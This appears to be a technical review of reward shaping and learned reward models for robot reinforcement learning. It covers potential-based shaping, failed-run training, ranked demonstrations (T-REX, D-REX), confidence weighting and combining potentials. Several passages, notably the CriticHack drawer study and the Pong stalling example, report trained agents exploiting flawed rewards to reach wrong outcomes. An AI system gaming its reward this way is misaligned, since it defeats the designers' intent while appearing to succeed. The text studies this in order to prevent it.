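A potential shifts the return of every policy by the same constant, as Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) restate in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, so shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies even when that ranking is wrong. The ranking can be wrong if, for example, a success detector accepts a half-open box.

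Robot researchers increasingly use one learned model both to guide the agent and to decide when it has succeeded. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million recordings. They found that a rival model, RoboReward, often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake.

Robometer has a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a middle drawer, using a different reward in each set of training runs. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the percentage-point changes for three of the rewards.

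| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

On a real arm, the share of wrong-drawer runs rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's signal. A designer who watched only the success rate would have thought that training with Robometer was going well.

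Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, but barely separated them from wrong-drawer runs. Luo and colleagues explain why this is enough to cause harm. Their training penalises the policy for moving far from where it started. Under this penalty, an outcome's ideal new frequency is proportional to its old frequency times exp(score/β), where β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose 70% of runs achieve nothing and score 0.1, 15% open the wrong drawer and score 0.6, and 15% succeed and score 0.7. With β = 0.5, the shares become 44%, 25% and 31%. Wrong-drawer runs become more common, even though they score lower than successes, because they score much higher than runs that achieve nothing.

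This rule can also be applied before training, by checking whether a known kind of failure scores higher than the runs it would replace. Its prediction held in all nine of their studies. They then repaired the reward by scoring edited images in which objects not named in the instruction stayed in their original places. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer runs rose by only 1.9. Using Robometer only as a potential, alongside a correct success signal, would also remove the long-run incentive to open the wrong drawer, though it would not stop the learner from being drawn to that drawer early in training.

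### Adding failed runs to the training data

The most direct remedy for narrow coverage is to train the reward model on failed runs as well. This is hard because nobody knows the right progress score for each moment of a failed run. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the model two runs at once and training it to predict which does the task better. A failed run then only needs to be ranked below a successful one.

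The tests used simulated tasks that the model had not seen in training. A model trained only to predict progress on 1,709 successful runs had a rank agreement of 0.63 with the true order of the runs. Training on comparisons as well, with the same successful runs, raised it to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failed runs raised it to 0.92. Adding the failed runs also doubled the amount of data, but the gain is so large that quantity is unlikely to explain all of it. The correlation with time hardly changed, from 0.96 in the first model to 0.98 in the last. This is consistent with the results for the transformer version of FLORA, which tracked time better than the original program but judged runs worse.

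In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) produced failures in simulation by making the robot collide, miss its grasp or drop the object. Leaving out failed runs raised their model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, they measured this error against their own rule for scoring failures, in which progress rises until the mishap and then decays, so the error shows how well the model learned that rule.

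Fang and colleagues reward the agent with the score itself instead of the change in score. In their simulated experiments, they scale the score so that its total over an episode can't exceed 1, the reward for success. An agent therefore can't earn more by staying near completion than by finishing, at least without discounting, but it can still earn more by finishing slowly than by finishing quickly.

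Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures barely helped. Videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and videos with a score for every moment improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The failure descriptions came from the same tasks as the test runs, so the benefit on a new task may be smaller.

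Robometer's trouble with drawers shows that even a large collection of failures can omit the one that matters. Not everyone agrees that failures are necessary, and *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations alone. Its model predicts how the scene should change next, and the reward depends on how closely the observed change matches that prediction in direction and size. A robot that moves the wrong way, overshoots or stands still gets a lower reward even if the resulting image looks like progress. Because the reward compares the robot with the demonstrator's normal movement, I would expect it to penalise an unfamiliar shortcut too.

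### Ranking demonstrations by quality

If someone can say which demonstrations are better, a learner can work out what the better ones have in common and go further in that direction. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced this idea as T-REX. A network gives each state a reward, and R is the total over a clip from a run. The training raises the probability

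exp(R_better)/[exp(R_better) + exp(R_worse)]

for pairs of clips from runs of known rank. If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 0.73. An ordinary agent then learns from this reward without seeing the real one.

T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games with 12 demonstrations per game. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the weak demonstrators tended to play long games without a clear winner, and the learned reward favoured such games. If such a reward were used as a shaping potential alongside the real score, it could slow learning but would not make stalling optimal.

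The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. When paid online workers ranked the Atari recordings, their accuracy was between 63% and 88%, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

D-REX, which *SPLASH!* (2025) uses as its starting point, removes the need for human rankings. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the noisier runs lower. This works if noise makes behaviour worse. In the two-route world, a clone of the bad demonstrator takes the long route unless noise sends it down the short one, so D-REX would rank the better route lower.

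The task reward can supply a more reliable ranking. Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, rank the agent's own runs by task reward and fit a dense reward to that order. They prove that in a deterministic world, two rewards that put all possible runs in the same order have the same optimal policies. This can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 and a gamble earns 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, so the safe action is better on average. Replacing 0.9 with 2 keeps the order of the three outcomes but makes the gamble better on average.

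More recent methods need less precise information from people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and matches or outperforms earlier rating and preference methods on simulated robots. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead uses a stated limit on how far the demonstrator falls short. In the two-route world, assuming perfect demonstrations would rule out the true reward, but a limit of 0.22 would be just large enough to allow it.

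Combining rankings with demonstrations can also go wrong. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a model that raises each demonstration's reward in proportion to its current estimate of that demonstration's quality, so an early mistake in the ranking reinforces itself.

### Weighting by confidence

Pan and colleagues estimate how good each demonstrator is without using rankings. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, and train a classifier to predict who produced each pair of state and action. If demonstrator A is good 90% of the time and B 30%, and both supply equal amounts of data, a good pair comes from A with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and a bad one with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.13. The classifier's output therefore indicates how good a pair is. The proportions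 aren't known in advance, so the method alternates between estimating them and scoring the pairs. Because it could also label good behaviour as bad and bad behaviour as good, an expert checks five examples.

When only about 10% of the data was optimal, their agent scored 5,932 on Ant, compared with 1,440 for GAIL trained on all the data and 5,542 for GAIL trained only on the optimal part. But the test suited the method, because all the bad data came from one half-trained policy, as the method assumes, and the researchers set the share of data to trust equal to the true share of optimal data. A designer could use the same weights when fitting a density or a progress function, but this experiment tested imitation without a task reward.

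### Combining several potentials

A weighted sum of fixed state potentials is another fixed state potential, so a designer can combine any number of them and keep the guarantee. The effect of a demonstrator's mistake on the combination depends on the formula.

Suppose nine recordings take the long route and one takes the short route, and each gives a potential of 1 to the states it visits. The average potential is 0.9 along the long route and 0.1 along the short one. The first step then earns −0.19 on the long route and −0.91 on the short one, so the shaping still favors the majority's route. Taking the maximum instead gives both routes a potential of 1, and either first step earns −0.1. This keeps the majority from outweighing a lone demonstrator, whether that demonstrator is good or bad.

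Averaging helps most when the errors are independent. In their locomotion experiments, Brown and colleagues averaged five reward networks, each trained on different random pairs of clips. The experiments didn't measure the benefit of averaging separately, and networks trained on the same demonstrations would share any systematic mistake in them. The direct evidence for averaging is therefore weaker than for using failed runs, rankings or weights.

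### When a biased start is cheap

Brys, Suay and their colleagues defend imperfect demonstrations on the grounds that the agent can recover later. In the two-route world, the agent loses little return before it recovers. It mostly earns 0.59 instead of 0.81 during the roughly 40 episodes of delay, a total loss of about 8 units. A demonstrator who reaches the goal by a detour is well worth that loss on a task where an unshaped agent might never find the goal.

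The argument holds only if the shaping reward's influence cancels out or ends, as it does in the peg task with misleading demonstrations and in PIES, where the advice fades. It fails if the horizon is permanently shortened, because the detour can then remain optimal for the problem the agent is solving. The agent must also keep exploring until it finds something better, which can take a long time. In Mario, the similarity agent was still behind the unshaped one after 20,000 episodes.

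Using data to set how quickly the guidance fades doesn't fully solve this. Bahrpeyma discusses Bayesian methods that treat the shaping reward as a prior belief and give it less weight as experience accumulates, but notes that a bad prior may not fade quickly enough. Other methods adjust the shaping according to the agent's measured performance, but none of those in Bahrpeyma's comparison guarantees that the optimal policies stay exactly the same.

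How much the delay matters also depends on where the agent trains. In a simulator, 980 wasted episodes may take minutes. On a real arm, at one minute per attempt, they would take more than 16 hours, and some exploratory attempts could break something.
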